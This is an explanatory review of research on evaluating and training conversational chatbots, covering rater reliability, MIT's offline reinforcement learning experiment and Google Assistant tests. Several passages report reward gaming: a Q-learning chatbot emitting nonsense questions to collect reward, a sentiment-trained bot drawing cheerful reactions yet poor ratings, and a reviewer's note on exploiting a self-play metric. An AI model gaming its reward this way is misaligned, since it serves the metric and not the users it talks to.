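Ji and colleagues argue that their method is also valid because the raters had taken part in the conversations they rated. That is an advantage over reading transcripts, but the raters were paid workers who had no reason to return to a chatbot they liked. They received $0.99 for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes.

### Anchoring

Showing raters an example of a good reply is another way to make their scores more consistent. But the example may influence the scores through anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number or example they see. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this with 77 paid workers in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. Each worker rated replies from three chatbots to 50 conversations, using any number they liked to score readability (how clear and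 fluent the reply was) and coherence (how well it fitted the conversation).

Santhanam and colleagues showed about half the workers a reference reply with a score of 100 on both qualities, and showed the others no reference. Within each half, some workers answered both questions on one screen and others answered them on separate screens. This made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

The reference raised the average rating from 58.9 to 72.9 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they were on separate screens. The replies were the same in every group, so changing the rating form alone could make a chatbot appear 8 to 14 points better.

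The reference also made raters more consistent in three of four comparisons. On an index where 1 is perfect consistency, when both questions were on one screen, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability ratings and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence ratings. When the questions were on separate screens, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell slightly for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84.

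The more reliable ratings may not have been more valid. The reference may have given workers a shared idea of what 100 meant, which workers who didn't see it had to decide for themselves. Or it may have pulled everyone who saw it towards the same number. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the workers saw the example and its score together and there was no independent measure of how good the replies were. Developers can compare average ratings only if they were collected with identical forms.

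### Asking about specific behaviours

Raters may also disagree because a question such as "how good was the conversation?" leaves them to decide what counts. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested more specific questions. In its method, ABC-Eval, workers read a conversation and answer yes or no to questions about each reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user or gets a fact wrong. Finch and colleagues tested 16 such labels on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. For the same conversations, they also collected one-to-five ratings of each reply and each whole conversation, and comparisons of pairs of conversations.

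The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose two people each flag 5 of 100 replies as offensive, but never the same ones. They agree on the other 90 replies, but if each had flagged 5 at random, they would have agreed slightly more on average, so alpha is slightly below zero.

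Finch and colleagues found that most of their labels were more reliable than ratings or comparisons, but showed this only in a chart. Two later papers on the same conversations give numbers. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) gives alphas for the ratings and comparisons. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) reports how common each behaviour was and how often two workers gave the same label (77% to 95% of the time, depending on the behaviour). The alphas for the labels in this table are calculated from those figures.

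| Quality | Rating of whole conversation | Comparison of two conversations | Related yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | 0.26 | 0.20 | Empathetic 0.51, lacks empathy 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.44 | Ignores user 0.57, irrelevant 0.46 |
| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.51 | Contradicts itself 0.41, contradicts user 0.43, repeats itself 0.55 |
| Informativeness | 0.41 | 0.19 | Incorrect fact 0.65 |
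| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.47 | None |

The labels have higher alphas than the ratings in every row, but agreement on them is still far from perfect. Two workers agreed on 93% of replies about whether the chatbot had contradicted itself, but because contradictions were rare, alpha was only 0.41. The format may not fully explain the higher alphas, since workers had to complete training and pass a test before they could label. In a small early trial, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.49 after the team divided the labels into smaller tasks, although the second group included more graduates.

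Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing validity, because Finch and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the overall ratings given by the students who had talked to the chatbots. The behaviour labels predicted these ratings best. Failures of empathy, relevance, consistency and common sense were the most informative, while factual accuracy had little relationship with the ratings. This supports the labels as a guide to what users like, but a developer who cares about accuracy has to measure it separately.

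Labeling a conversation took a median of 15 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for rating it as a whole. But the labels gave more information per conversation. With 32 conversations per chatbot, overall ratings showed a significant difference in only one of the six possible pairs of chatbots. The label for incorrect facts showed one in all six pairs, and the label for self-contradiction in five. Finch and colleagues recommend using an overall rating to measure overall quality, and adding labels to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

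In the 2023 study of evaluator groups, the students who had the conversations and the workers who read them showed low agreement on overall quality, with an alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.16 for comparisons. The differences between the chatbots' average ratings were much more similar across these groups. Readers' ratings may therefore be adequate for ranking chatbots, but they are a poor guide to how one user felt about one conversation.

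### Longer conversations with newer models

The chatbots in these four experiments made obvious mistakes that raters could agree on. Newer models make fewer, and this may change which questions work. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected judgements of replies from models including GPT-5, with five raters for each reply. In a trial, they asked which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters struggled when both were reasonable, and having to choose made them agree less, so Subasic and colleagues instead asked whether each reply was reasonable, yes or no.

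Comparisons can still be reliable when raters have a clear basis for choosing. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people judged each pair of replies to someone in distress, one from a person and one from a language model. Their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to alpha. Raters also still agree well when labelling specific behaviours. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators looked for signs of emotional dependence and harm in conversations with AI companions, and the median alpha was 0.76. The median excludes 13 of the 49 labels because the behaviours they describe never occurred. These figures come from different tasks and raters, so they don't show that one format is better than the other.

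The largest recent experiment asked people different questions about the same conversations. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US to compare 28 models, two at a time. Participants chose their own topic, and each message they sent went to both models. After at least three exchanges, they chose a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

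Raters judged 10% of comparisons to be ties overall, but 65% to be ties on trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary conversation may offer little evidence about whether a model is safe. If so, a tie is the honest answer, and a question that produced fewer ties would not be more valid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on all five questions, but other models' ranks varied. xAI's Grok 3, for example, ranked second on reasoning and eighth on communication style.

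Sending the same messages to both models makes the comparison fairer but prevents either conversation from developing naturally. If one model asks a good question, the user's answer also goes to the other model, which didn't ask the question. The method may therefore undervalue models that are good at leading a conversation.

Petrova and colleagues also found that age affected the rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of the disagreement that lowers reliability scores is therefore a real difference in taste. Better questions and more careful raters would not remove it, and an average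 rating will depend on who was asked.

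## MIT's 2020 experiment: training on users' votes and on cues in their replies

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google trained chatbots on implicit feedback, such as laughter and cheerful replies, and on users' votes. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, report that their training method beat earlier methods of the same kind. But people rated the trained chatbots lower than the original chatbot, which had not been trained on feedback.

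### Collecting the conversations

The team trained more than 40 chatbots of different designs on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, then put them on a website where people could talk to them about anything. Each reply had upvote and downvote buttons, which the team encouraged people to use. After the chat, they rated the chatbot on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (how well its replies fitted the user's messages) and empathy.

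The website collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. To keep the chatbots from learning bad behaviour from users, the team removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs, and 45,179 pairs remained. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot within a day of releasing it because it had picked up offensive language from the public.

Jaques and colleagues say their data came from online task workers in the United States. The "users" in this experiment were therefore largely paid raters, although they could say whatever they liked.

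### Choosing which cues to reward

The team wrote formulas for about 30 possible rewards. Some measured features of the user's next message, such as its length or how often it contained "ha" or "lol". Others measured features of the chatbot's reply, or how well it matched the user's message. To measure sentiment, the team used DeepMoji, a model that predicts which emojis would accompany a text, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight.

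They then compared each measure's average for upvoted replies, downvoted replies and replies with no vote. If upvoted replies scored higher than downvoted ones, the measure was a candidate for training. The final reward combined eight measures:

| What the reward measures | Cue | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| User's next message | Positive sentiment | 10% |
| User's next message | Laughter | 10% |
| Match between message and reply | Shared words | 15% |
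| Match between message and reply | Similar meaning | 15% |
| Chatbot's own reply | Asking a question | 10% |
| Chatbot's own reply | Positive sentiment | 10% |
| Chatbot's own reply | Few repeated words within a reply | 15% |
| Chatbot's own reply | Few repeated words across the conversation | 15% |

Only 20% of the weight depends on how the user reacted. Another 50% depends on the chatbot's words alone, so a chatbot could earn that part regardless of how the user felt. The case for rewarding questions is also weaker than for the other cues, because the paper's appendix does not list questions among the measures that matched the votes.

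Conversation length failed the check because it was no higher for upvoted replies. But the length measure gave each reply half as much credit as the next one, so an early reply that got the user talking would have received almost none. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study on the same platform, compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst and found that people talked longer in the best ones. Length may therefore be a sign of how good a whole conversation was, but it is little help in identifying which replies were good.

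People upvoted cheerful replies in the stored conversations, but most replies there were not especially cheerful, so the check cannot show that people would like a chatbot that is cheerful all the time.

### Why learning from stored conversations is difficult

The team wanted to test the chatbots before the public talked to them, so they used offline reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this as learning from a dataset fixed before training begins. In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, a program tries new actions and learns from the results, but here it could learn only from the recorded replies of the 40 original chatbots.

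The starting point was Q-learning, which MILABOT's developers had used to choose among at most 22 ready-made replies. Here the algorithm had to write each reply itself, choosing one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. It estimates the value of each possible word with the formula

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the next word and r is the immediate reward. The last term is the value of the best word that could come after a, given the new state of the conversation, s′. The discount γ, 0.5 in this experiment, makes later rewards count for less.

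The trouble comes from using the highest estimate. If every word is really worth 0, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 8 estimates, a typical number of actions in a video game, will average about 1.4, and the highest of 20,000 will average about 4. The algorithm treats this error as real reward and passes half of it back to the previous word, then half of that to the word before.

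The errors are worst for words that never appear in similar conversations in the data, because the data has no examples that would lower those estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum can select these unseen actions. An online learner would soon correct the mistake by using the overvalued phrase and getting a poor reaction, but an offline learner never gets that reaction, so the mistake persists.

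In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two programs with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data came in. The other did much worse in every trial. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proposes learning from actions whose estimated values are less uncertain.

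In the MIT experiment, plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that constantly asked questions and made every reply the maximum length of 30 words and punctuation marks. The reward gave half a point for a question word such as "where" and half a point for a question mark, whether or not the question made sense. When a user asked what was up, the chatbot responded with fragments including "how do you work for you". Its next reply began "where did you say to me?" A longer sample appears in the team's earlier preprint, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. In that sample, the user thanks the chatbot, which then returns to its opening question.

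### Keeping the chatbot close to ordinary language

The team's main remedy was to penalise the chatbot for departing from the language model it started as. That model had learned from real conversations, so it gave nonsense a very low probability. The training objective was

E[r] / c − KL(policy ‖ language model)

The policy is the chatbot's rule for choosing words, and E[r] is the average reward it earns. The constant c, which the team set to 2, sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the chatbot still behaves exactly like the language model, and grows quickly if the chatbot often writes things the language model would almost never write.

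For a single reply, the best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each reply's probability under the language model by exp(reward / c), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose there are three possible replies and c is 2:

| Reply | Probability before training | Reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but sensible | 90% | 0 | 77% |
| Friendly and sensible | 10% | 2 | 23% |
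| Nonsense with a question mark | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.01% |

A chatbot that maximised reward alone would always choose the nonsense. With the penalty, the friendly reply becomes more than twice as likely and the nonsense remains very rare.

The penalty also encourages variety. One part favours words to which the language model assigns high probability. The other favours spreading probability over many words, which counteracts a common failure in which a chatbot gives the same few replies to everything.

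Jaques and colleagues tested the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with Ψ-learning, a variant that replaces Q-learning's maximum with a smoother function of all the options. The chatbots wrote more natural sentences and became polite and cheerful. One wished a user a great day, and the user thanked it for being sweet.

The penalty became a standard part of RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adopted it at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, crediting Jaques's earlier work. They noted that it also keeps a chatbot within the range of responses for which the reward model's scores are valid. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective, including the penalty. However,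 the penalty discourages useful departures from the original model as well as harmful ones. In experiments on arithmetic, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) got better results by relaxing it where the original model was uncertain.

### A pessimistic estimate

The team's other remedy was to lower the estimated value of words for which there was little evidence. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network. The algorithm estimated each future value five times, with different parts switched off each time, and kept the lowest estimate.

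Suppose the five estimates for a common word are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and those for a rare word are 0.5, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. The rare word has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but the algorithm now favours the common word because its lowest estimate is higher, 1.9 against 0.5. This method takes less computation than the usual alternative of training several networks and taking their lowest estimate.

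### How people rated the trained chatbots

For the final test, the team recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who gave 600 sets of ratings. They talked to each chatbot for at least six turns before rating it. The table shows the main comparison, with 40 ratings per chatbot and 95% confidence intervals. The total is the sum of the five scales, so it can range from 5 to 35.

| Chatbot | Total | Quality | Diversity | Votes | Human reward |
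|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no training on feedback | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 4.05 ± 0.52 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 2.65 ± 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 2.30 ± 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 ± 1.29 | 1.80 ± 0.41 | 3.22 ± 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with dropout estimate | 9.38 ± 1.31 | 1.53 ± 0.24 | 1.60 ± 0.32 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
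| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.13 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

Human reward combines positive sentiment and laughter in users' messages. Human reward and votes are both standardised, so a score of 0 is average.

Among the trained chatbots, the two with the KL penalty had the highest totals. Jaques and colleagues found that these two together scored significantly better than the other three. The better of the two clearly beat plain Q-learning, by 3.48 points with a margin of error of 1.86. Its lead over batch-constrained Q-learning, a method from Fujimoto and colleagues, is less certain, at 2.01 points with a margin of 2.05. That method was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed for continuous movements and the MIT team had to leave out a component that may have been important.

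The dropout estimate made little difference by itself, raising the total by 0.68 points, well within the margin of 1.63. Jaques and colleagues credit it with a modest improvement in fluency, but in their results fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15.

The baseline beat them all. Its lead over the best trained chatbot was 3.85 points, and the margin of error for that difference is

√(1.93² + 1.59²) = 2.50 points

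so the gap in total score is larger than chance would normally produce. On the quality scale alone, the gap was 0.42 points and the margin is

√(0.46² + 0.44²) = 0.64 points

so this gap could be due to chance, since 40 ratings per chatbot can reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.9 points or more.

Both margins are approximate, because the formula assumes that different people rated each chatbot, but each worker rated seven or eight of them. If a harsh rater marks both chatbots down, the harshness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the true margins are probably smaller and the gap in quality may be real.

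An earlier set of ratings gives this some support. The team had run a similar test for the 2019 preprint, with a slightly better baseline and only 14,232 pairs of messages. The preprint mentions in a footnote that training had not improved the quality ratings, and the 2020 paper's appendix gives the baseline's scores. The baseline scored 18.59 in total, against 14.67 for the best trained chatbot. On quality it scored 3.11 against 2.33, a gap of 0.78, which exceeds the margin of 0.58. But another trained chatbot scored 2.60 on quality, and its gap of 0.51 from the baseline is within the margin of 0.59.

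Both chatbots with the KL penalty drew more positive reactions than the baseline. They scored 0.10 and 0.25 on human reward, the measure closest to their training, against −0.04 for the baseline. The paper gives no intervals for these scores, so the differences may be partly chance. The same people nevertheless gave the baseline more upvotes and higher ratings. They may have responded cheerfully to cheerful remarks out of politeness. A user who thanks a chatbot for a compliment raises its human reward, even if the rest of the conversation is dull.

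### Why training made the ratings worse

The largest part of the baseline's lead came from diversity, where it scored 1.40 points higher than the best of the trained chatbots. In the test transcripts, the trained chatbots did repeat themselves more, although 30% of their reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suspect that there was too little data and the chatbots settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

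The choice of rewards is probably also to blame. The team's method outperformed the alternatives on two standard control problems, one of which is balancing a pole on a moving cart. The reward in those problems directly measures success. For conversation, the team used a weighted sum of eight cues, which a chatbot could increase without becoming better to talk to. The comparison isn't conclusive, because balancing a pole means choosing between two actions, while writing a reply means choosing among thousands of words.

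Collecting fresh data during training might have helped. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained once, on the original model's outputs, with one they kept updating as the model changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the updated version's results 71% of the time. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, updating made no difference.

### Training on one cue at a time

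The team also trained eight chatbots, each on a single reward, with the KL penalty and Ψ-learning. Seven used cues from the conversation and one used the votes. Their totals ranged from 12.05 to 15.48.

Jaques and colleagues conclude that the cues worked better than the votes. People voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though the team had asked them to, so most replies had no vote for the algorithm to learn from. The chatbot trained on votes also did not attract more votes than the others. But its total rating of 14.53 was the third highest of the eight, and it trailed the best by 0.95 points, with a margin of 2.78. The experiment therefore shows that votes were scarce, but not that training on them produced a worse chatbot. Meta later trained its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on reactions to single replies.

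Of these eight chatbots, the one with the highest total had learned only to avoid repetition. Its score of 15.48 is close to the baseline's 16.03, but different people probably rated the two. There were 600 ratings, which is the number you would get if 40 workers rated seven chatbots and another 40 rated these eight.

Users' reactions and ratings diverged most clearly for the chatbot trained to express positive sentiment. It had the highest human reward of the eight, 0.14, but the lowest total rating, 12.05, so a developer who measured only reactions would have picked the chatbot that people rated worst.

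### Predicting ratings from self-play

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to predict a chatbot's ratings without a live test, from conversations that it held with itself, a procedure called self-play. Smith and colleagues later had people judge such conversations, but here a formula did the scoring:

1. *Collect ratings.* People talked to 12 chatbots and gave 565 sets of ratings, between 36 and 56 for each chatbot.
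2. *Fit a formula.* The team measured sentiment, similarity, questions and message length in these conversations, then found the weighted sum that best predicted the quality ratings. For each chatbot they used only the ratings of the other 11, so that its own ratings could not influence its score.
3. *Score the self-play.* The chatbot held 100 conversations of ten turns with itself. The team applied the formula to each and took the average.

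Across the 12 chatbots, these scores correlated at more than 0.7 with people's quality ratings and more than 0.8 with their empathy ratings. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report correlations below 0.5 for older metrics.

With only 12 chatbots, however, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The chatbots were also variants of only three designs, each trained on film dialogue or on Reddit, with or without an extra training step. The Reddit versions nearly all got higher quality ratings than the film versions. A score based only on which dataset a chatbot was trained on would have had a correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, so the self-play score may have measured little more than this difference.

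The comparison with older metrics is also doubtful. One of these metrics measures how similar the words of a reply are to those of a reference answer. Its correlation with quality is 0.87 when calculated from the published averages for the 12 chatbots, so the reported figures of less than 0.5 presumably come from a different calculation.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that a chatbot could easily exploit self-play by ignoring the opening message and reciting human conversations memorised from its training data, which the formula would score highly. Another reviewer asked how a chatbot talking to itself could represent users with very different personalities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended the score for testing finished chatbots, and warned against training on it without precautions. One precaution they suggested was to have the chatbot talk to a copy of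 itself that stayed fixed during training.

### Training on self-play

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots in this way. Each chatbot practiced in seven-message conversations with a copy of itself. The reward came from formulas that combined sentiment, questions, similarity, low repetition and low toxicity. Unlike an offline learner, the chatbot could try new replies and receive a reward for them, but no person reacted to them during training.

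Saleh and colleagues compared two ways of applying the rewards. One used REINFORCE to adjust the probability of each word. The other, their own method, also adjusted an earlier step that determines the general content of a reply. They expected this to help with qualities such as repetition, which are hard to control one word at a time.

Paid raters scored the chatbots on four seven-point scales. The new method's total was 14.49, the baseline's was 14.27 and REINFORCE's was 13.84. A chatbot trained offline, with the method from the 2019 preprint, scored 11.17. Saleh and colleagues present 14.49 as an improvement over the baseline but give no confidence intervals. In the MIT team's 2020 test, differences of less than about two points could plausibly have been due to chance, so a lead of 0.22 is no evidence of a better chatbot. The scores do suggest that the new method avoided the large drop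 in ratings that followed offline training.

Training did change specific behaviours. The baseline model used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds.

When rewarded for asking questions, the chatbot trained with REINFORCE asked the same question over and over, while the one trained with the new method asked varied questions. Of the ten chatbots that Saleh and colleagues trained on single rewards, the one that asked varied questions had the highest quality rating, 3.27. The repetitive one had the lowest, 2.39, even though its conversations were the longest of the ten.

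## Google Assistant: paid raters and real users ranked the same models differently

The MIT team tested its chatbots on paid raters but not on people using a product. Google researchers trained several versions of a chatbot that talked about animals, had paid raters score them, and then tried them on users of Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. The version that raters scored lowest did better with users than the system already in service, and the version they scored highest did slightly worse than that system.

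The team published a research paper on the experiment in 2022. *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023) is a shorter account.

### How the chatbot chose its replies

The design came from an earlier Google chatbot that discussed basketball, which Szpektor, Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dynamic Composition for Conversational Domain Exploration*. It builds each reply in three steps:

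1. *Propose.* Separate programs called content providers each suggest a sentence. One might offer a fact, another a quiz and another a question for the user.
2. *Select.* A selection policy picks one suggestion. The providers then propose sentences to follow it, and the process repeats until the policy ends the reply.
3. *Join.* A set of rules turns the chosen sentences into natural speech, for example by replacing a repeated name with a pronoun.

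If a user asks how much an elephant weighs, the chatbot might give the weight, compare it with a school bus and ask whether the user wants to hear more. MILABOT also selected from ready-made suggestions, but it used only one per reply.

To train the animal chatbot, a dozen evaluators held about 20,000 conversations and rated its replies from −3 to 7. In the basketball project, which used the same scale, a negative score meant that a sentence was out of context or didn't answer the user's question. A positive score reflected how relevant and interesting the sentence was.

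The existing system used these ratings to pick the best next sentence. The new policies used a form of Q-learning called Stochastic Action Q-Learning (SAQL), which also counts the ratings that later replies are likely to receive. "Stochastic action" means the available choices change from turn to turn, because the providers propose different sentences each time.

This was offline reinforcement learning, like the MIT experiment, but overestimated values were less of a danger because the policy chose among a few fluent sentences instead of 20,000 words.

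### Estimating a score from stored conversations

Before asking anyone to talk to the new policies, the team estimated their scores from the stored conversations. This is called off-policy evaluation because it uses one policy's conversations to judge another.

A plain average of the stored ratings would describe the old policy. The estimate has to correct for how often the new policy would make each choice. Suppose the old policy offered a fact 80% of the time and a question 20% of the time, and that facts earned an average rating of 3 and questions 5. The old policy's average is

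0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4

A new policy would offer facts 40% of the time and questions 60%. Each stored fact therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each stored question a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. The estimate for the new policy is

0.8 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 × 5 = 4.2

The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the few stored questions. By a standard formula, 1,000 stored replies with these weights are equivalent to only about 500 unweighted ones. The loss is greater for whole conversations, since the simplest method multiplies the weights of all the turns together. If every turn offered the same choice, 1,000 stored conversations of five turns would be equivalent to about 31 unweighted ones, and 1,000 conversations of ten turns to about one.

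Google's team used a method that avoids this multiplication, so the weights don't grow with every turn. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates a single ratio for each combination of situation and choice: how often the new policy would arrive at it, divided by how often it appears in the data. The ratio is undefined for a combination that never appears in the data, so the old conversations must include everything the new policy might do.

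A test of a related method on 29 chatbots shows how much this matters. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, predicted each chatbot's scores from people's conversations with the other 28. Across ten measures of quality, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 with the scores people gave. When the researchers removed conversations with chatbots similar to the one being tested, the correlation fell to 0.65. With only a tenth of the data, it was 0.73. The method therefore works best for small changes to a chatbot that people have already rated many times, and is least reliable for very new designs.

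Google's estimate was also limited because the stored ratings came from paid evaluators. Even a perfect estimate would predict only what evaluators thought of a policy, not whether users wanted something else.

### What raters and users preferred

The team next had paid raters hold 200 conversations with each model, without knowing which model they were talking to. Then, in December 2021 and January 2022, it ran an A/B test on a small share of Google Assistant users. Users started the conversation by asking about an animal, with a question such as "How does a lion sound?" The control was the system already in service.

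The table shows the models with the highest and lowest rater scores. The live figures are changes relative to the control.

| Model | Average score from paid raters | Result with live users |
|---|---|---|
| SAQL-Reg-E2E | 6.53 (highest) | Slightly worse than the control |
| SAQL-RNN | 5.17 (lowest) | Conversation length +30%, explicit praise +32%, explicit complaints −18%, cooperative answers to the chatbot's questions +8%, refusals and other uncooperative answers +112% |

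The paper gives the increase in length as 30% in a table and 32% in the text. Cohen and Boutilier also give 30%, so 30% is probably correct.

The two tests differed in what they measured as well as in who took part. Raters gave scores, whereas the team inferred users' satisfaction from what they said and how long they stayed, without asking them to rate the chatbot. Rater scores did not predict users' behaviour, but users might have agreed with the raters if they had been asked for scores. Ratings and behaviour differed in the MIT experiment, where people responded cheerfully to chatbots that they then rated poorly.

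### Judging one reply at a time

One explanation for the reversal is that raters judged each reply in isolation and so missed its effect on the rest of the conversation. Cohen and Boutilier give an example in which a user declines to hear about "today's animal". The older system goes back to playing animal sounds, which the user has already shown an interest in, while the new one tries fun facts. A rater might reasonably prefer the sounds as the safer reply, but conversations about sounds tend to move to a new animal every turn, with little to say about any of them.

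The new policy's behavior fits this explanation. It ended 20% more of its turns with a question, chose 31% more factual content and drew on 26% more content providers per conversation. When the conversation was about facts, it changed the subject in 60% more turns. A change of subject may keep the conversation going even if it looks irrelevant by itself.

A policy trained on ratings of single replies could learn to give lower-rated replies that prolong the conversation, because Q-learning adds up future ratings and a longer conversation can have a higher total even if its average is lower. Six replies with an average rating of 5.17 total 31.0 points, while four with an average of 6.53 total 26.1. (Discounting later ratings would narrow this difference.) Scoring the policy by its average rating therefore penalises behaviour that its training encouraged.

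But taking later ratings into account can't be the whole explanation, because SAQL-Reg-E2E also learned to do this and did slightly worse with users than the control. The two models differed in design, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

Rating whole conversations doesn't guarantee agreement with users either. In the basketball project, raters scored entire conversations from one to five, and gave the new chatbot 4.45 against 3.89 for the ordinary Google Assistant. When Szpektor and colleagues tested it on users for the whole 2018–19 season, users asked 3.9% more basketball questions, but explicit complaints also rose by 23.5%. The raters had correctly predicted the greater interest but not the annoyance.

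Later researchers have tried two ways to make training account for more than the next reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) trains on people's comparisons of whole conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, then rewards the reply according to how well those continuations serve the user's goal. But *InterMT* (2025), which collected judgements of both single turns and whole conversations with text and images, found that preferences about single turns were generally the better guide to what people valued. Which unit is better to rate may depend on whether a chatbot's main faults are in its individual replies or in how those replies affect the rest of the conversation.

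### Raters who keep talking

A second explanation is that raters stay in conversations that users would leave. Raters have a job to finish, and Szpektor and colleagues observe that they carry on even after a conversation becomes awkward. If everyone keeps talking, a test cannot detect that one chatbot is better at holding people's attention, which seems to have been SAQL-RNN's main strength.

Older experiments with a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh support the idea that recruited people are more patient. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares 200 calls from the public with calls made from a laboratory by 39 recruits from the University of Pittsburgh. The recruits took more turns and said more in each one, while members of the public interrupted and asked for help more often. By an automatic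 measure, the recruits completed 80.7% of their tasks and the public 67%.

A competition using the same bus service produced a reversal like Google's. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, compared three systems, first with testers who were mostly speech researchers and then with real callers. The table shows the share of calls in which each system gave a correct result, with standard errors, and the average call length.

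| System | Correct, testers | Correct, real callers | Call length, testers | Call length, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% ± 5.0 | 60.3% ± 1.9 | 155 seconds | 111 seconds |
| 3 | 89.4% ± 3.6 | 64.6% ± 2.3 | 96 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 74.6% ± 4.8 | 71.9% ± 1.7 | 154 seconds | 126 seconds |

System 3 led system 4 by 14.8 percentage points with testers and trailed it by 7.3 with real callers. Each difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so either is unlikely to be due to chance.

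Black and colleagues attribute most of the change to speech recognition. System 3's word error rate rose from 27.9% with testers to 42.5% with real callers, while system 4's rose only from 27.5% to 35.7%. Testers also made longer calls, but they did so with all three systems, so patience doesn't explain why system 3 fell so far. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the answers easier to recognise. The testers, who were researchers, may have spoken clearly whatever the prompt.

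Differences between raters' and users' surroundings may also have affected Google's results. Raters do not usually talk to an assistant in a moving car or over a television. In the basketball experiment, replies of more than two sentences or phrases drew significantly more complaints on speakers without a screen, where users cannot skim a long reply, so the team shortened the replies.

Patience and surroundings explain why raters might overlook a chatbot's strengths, but not why they gave SAQL-RNN the lowest score. The first explanation accounts for that score better, because raters probably saw the chatbot's changes of subject as poor replies. Together, the two explanations account for the results better than either does alone.

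### How much could be chance

The third explanation is that raters' scores varied widely, but its importance depends on what the paper's plus-or-minus figures mean. If they are standard deviations, they describe how much scores differed between individual conversations, and the uncertainty in an average of 200 conversations is about 14 times smaller (√200 ≈ 14.1).

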